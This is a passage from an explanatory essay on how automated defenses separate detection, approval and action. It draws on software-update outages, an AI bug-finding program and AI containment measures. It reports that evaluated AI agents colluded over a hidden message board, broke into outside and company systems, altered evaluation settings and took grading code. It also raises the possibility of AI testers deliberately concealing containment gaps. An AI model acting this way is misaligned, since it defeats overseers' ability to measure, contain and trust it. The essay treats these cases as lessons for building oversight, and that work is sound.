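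The failure occurred between authorization and actuation, where one approval covered every customer at once. No attacker was involved, and no system misjudged a threat. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages and let customers delay them, but it did not do the same for the detection files, which it used to respond quickly to new attacks. After the outage, it began releasing those files in stages too and gave customers more control over when they arrive.

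If the company had first sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. Waiting an hour would also have left the other 99 percent without the new protection for that time. That delay hardly matters against most attackers, but it is far too long against a worm that doubles in seconds. A wait of a few minutes might be a reasonable compromise, since it would reveal faults that crash machines at once, though it would miss slower ones.

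Cloudflare had a smaller failure of this kind on 5 December 2025. Its engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the main change gradually, but switched off an internal testing tool through a channel that reaches the whole network within seconds. This channel, which staff used to adjust the defense, had almost no limits, although the company's attack-blocking rules had strict ones. Switching off the tool triggered an old bug, and about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles failed for around 25 minutes.

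### Finding flaws faster than anyone repairs them

Leaving repairs to other people can delay protection by months, compared with minutes or hours for staging a release. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking, so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic calls the program Project Glasswing and keeps a public ledger of the flaws found.

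In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a critical review of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. At the average pace since April, the remaining repairs would take more than a decade.

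The situation is probably somewhat better than the ledger indicates. Maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating it, and some reports may have been only weeks old. Even with a generous correction for both, many reported flaws would still be waiting for repair.

Glasswing resembles a divided chain in which AI does the detection and much of the assessment, while maintainers authorize and make the repair. Maintainers can tell whether a reported flaw is real and whether the repair would break something else. The division also keeps the AI from having the power to change thousands of widely used programs, which would be very dangerous if an attacker captured it. But better detection adds little protection until the later stages speed up as well. Protection also depends on owners installing the repair, since Slammer infected machines whose owners had not installed an existing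 patch.

The backlog is also a risk, because a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be valuable to an attacker. AI could help by sending each maintainer a tested repair with the report, so the maintainer reviews a small change instead of writing one. This would keep authorization separate, but it would not help much if one volunteer received fifty repairs in a week and approved them all without reading them.

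### Isolated agents that exchanged messages

In all these cases the designers knew which components could communicate, but OpenAI's engineers did not when they evaluated the hacking skills of AI agents in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

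OpenAI later reported that on 19 July five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. The agents changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. The equivalent in a defense system would be components under test gaining access to the equipment used to evaluate them.

The agents in this incident were under evaluation rather than serving as defenders. They had an offensive task and the skills for it, and they far outnumbered a hospital's four systems. We therefore can't use the incident to estimate how often an assessor and an authorizer would collude. It also doesn't show that every agent with a communication channel will misuse it, since about 500 of the agents that communicated did not join the attack.

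A design document cannot establish that components are isolated. Drexler lists few and narrow communication channels among the conditions that hinder collusion, but a group of current AI agents got around such limits in an environment that a leading AI company believed it controlled. This matters for all three hand-offs, because each assumes that messages travel only along the planned route. Operators who want to rely on separation have to keep looking for traffic between components that should have none, and have skilled testers try to open a connection before the system goes into service.

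### A stop control outside the model

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards the company now uses. Frontier models are trained without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

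The halt system keeps actuation separate from the AI models it acts on, so stopping a misbehaving model does not depend on that model recognizing its misbehavior or agreeing to stop. Here the AI model is the possible threat, and the 35-second figure measures the hand-off from authorization to actuation.

The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide on a halt. Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on what the model is doing. A worm like Slammer would grow about seventeenfold in that time, while a model slowly exploring a network it should not be in would achieve much less. Stopping the output also cannot recall a message the model has already sent or repair a machine it has already changed, so the lack of an internet connection probably matters more than the speed of the switch.

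Strong models may find gaps in the containment that people would miss, but using them as testers gives a detector's job to systems much like the ones being contained. A tester could have the same blind spots as those systems or, if it had aims of its own, deliberately fail to report a gap it could use. People could check for this by planting known gaps and counting how many the testers report, as the hospital can release harmless test worms to check its detector.

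Halting an AI model by mistake usually only wastes computing time and delays the work, because engineers can restart the job. Isolating a hospital ward by mistake may kill someone. An AI company can therefore act on much weaker evidence than a hospital can, and could let any one of several monitors order a halt without confirmation from another. Restarting the model, rather than halting it, would justify a two-person rule.
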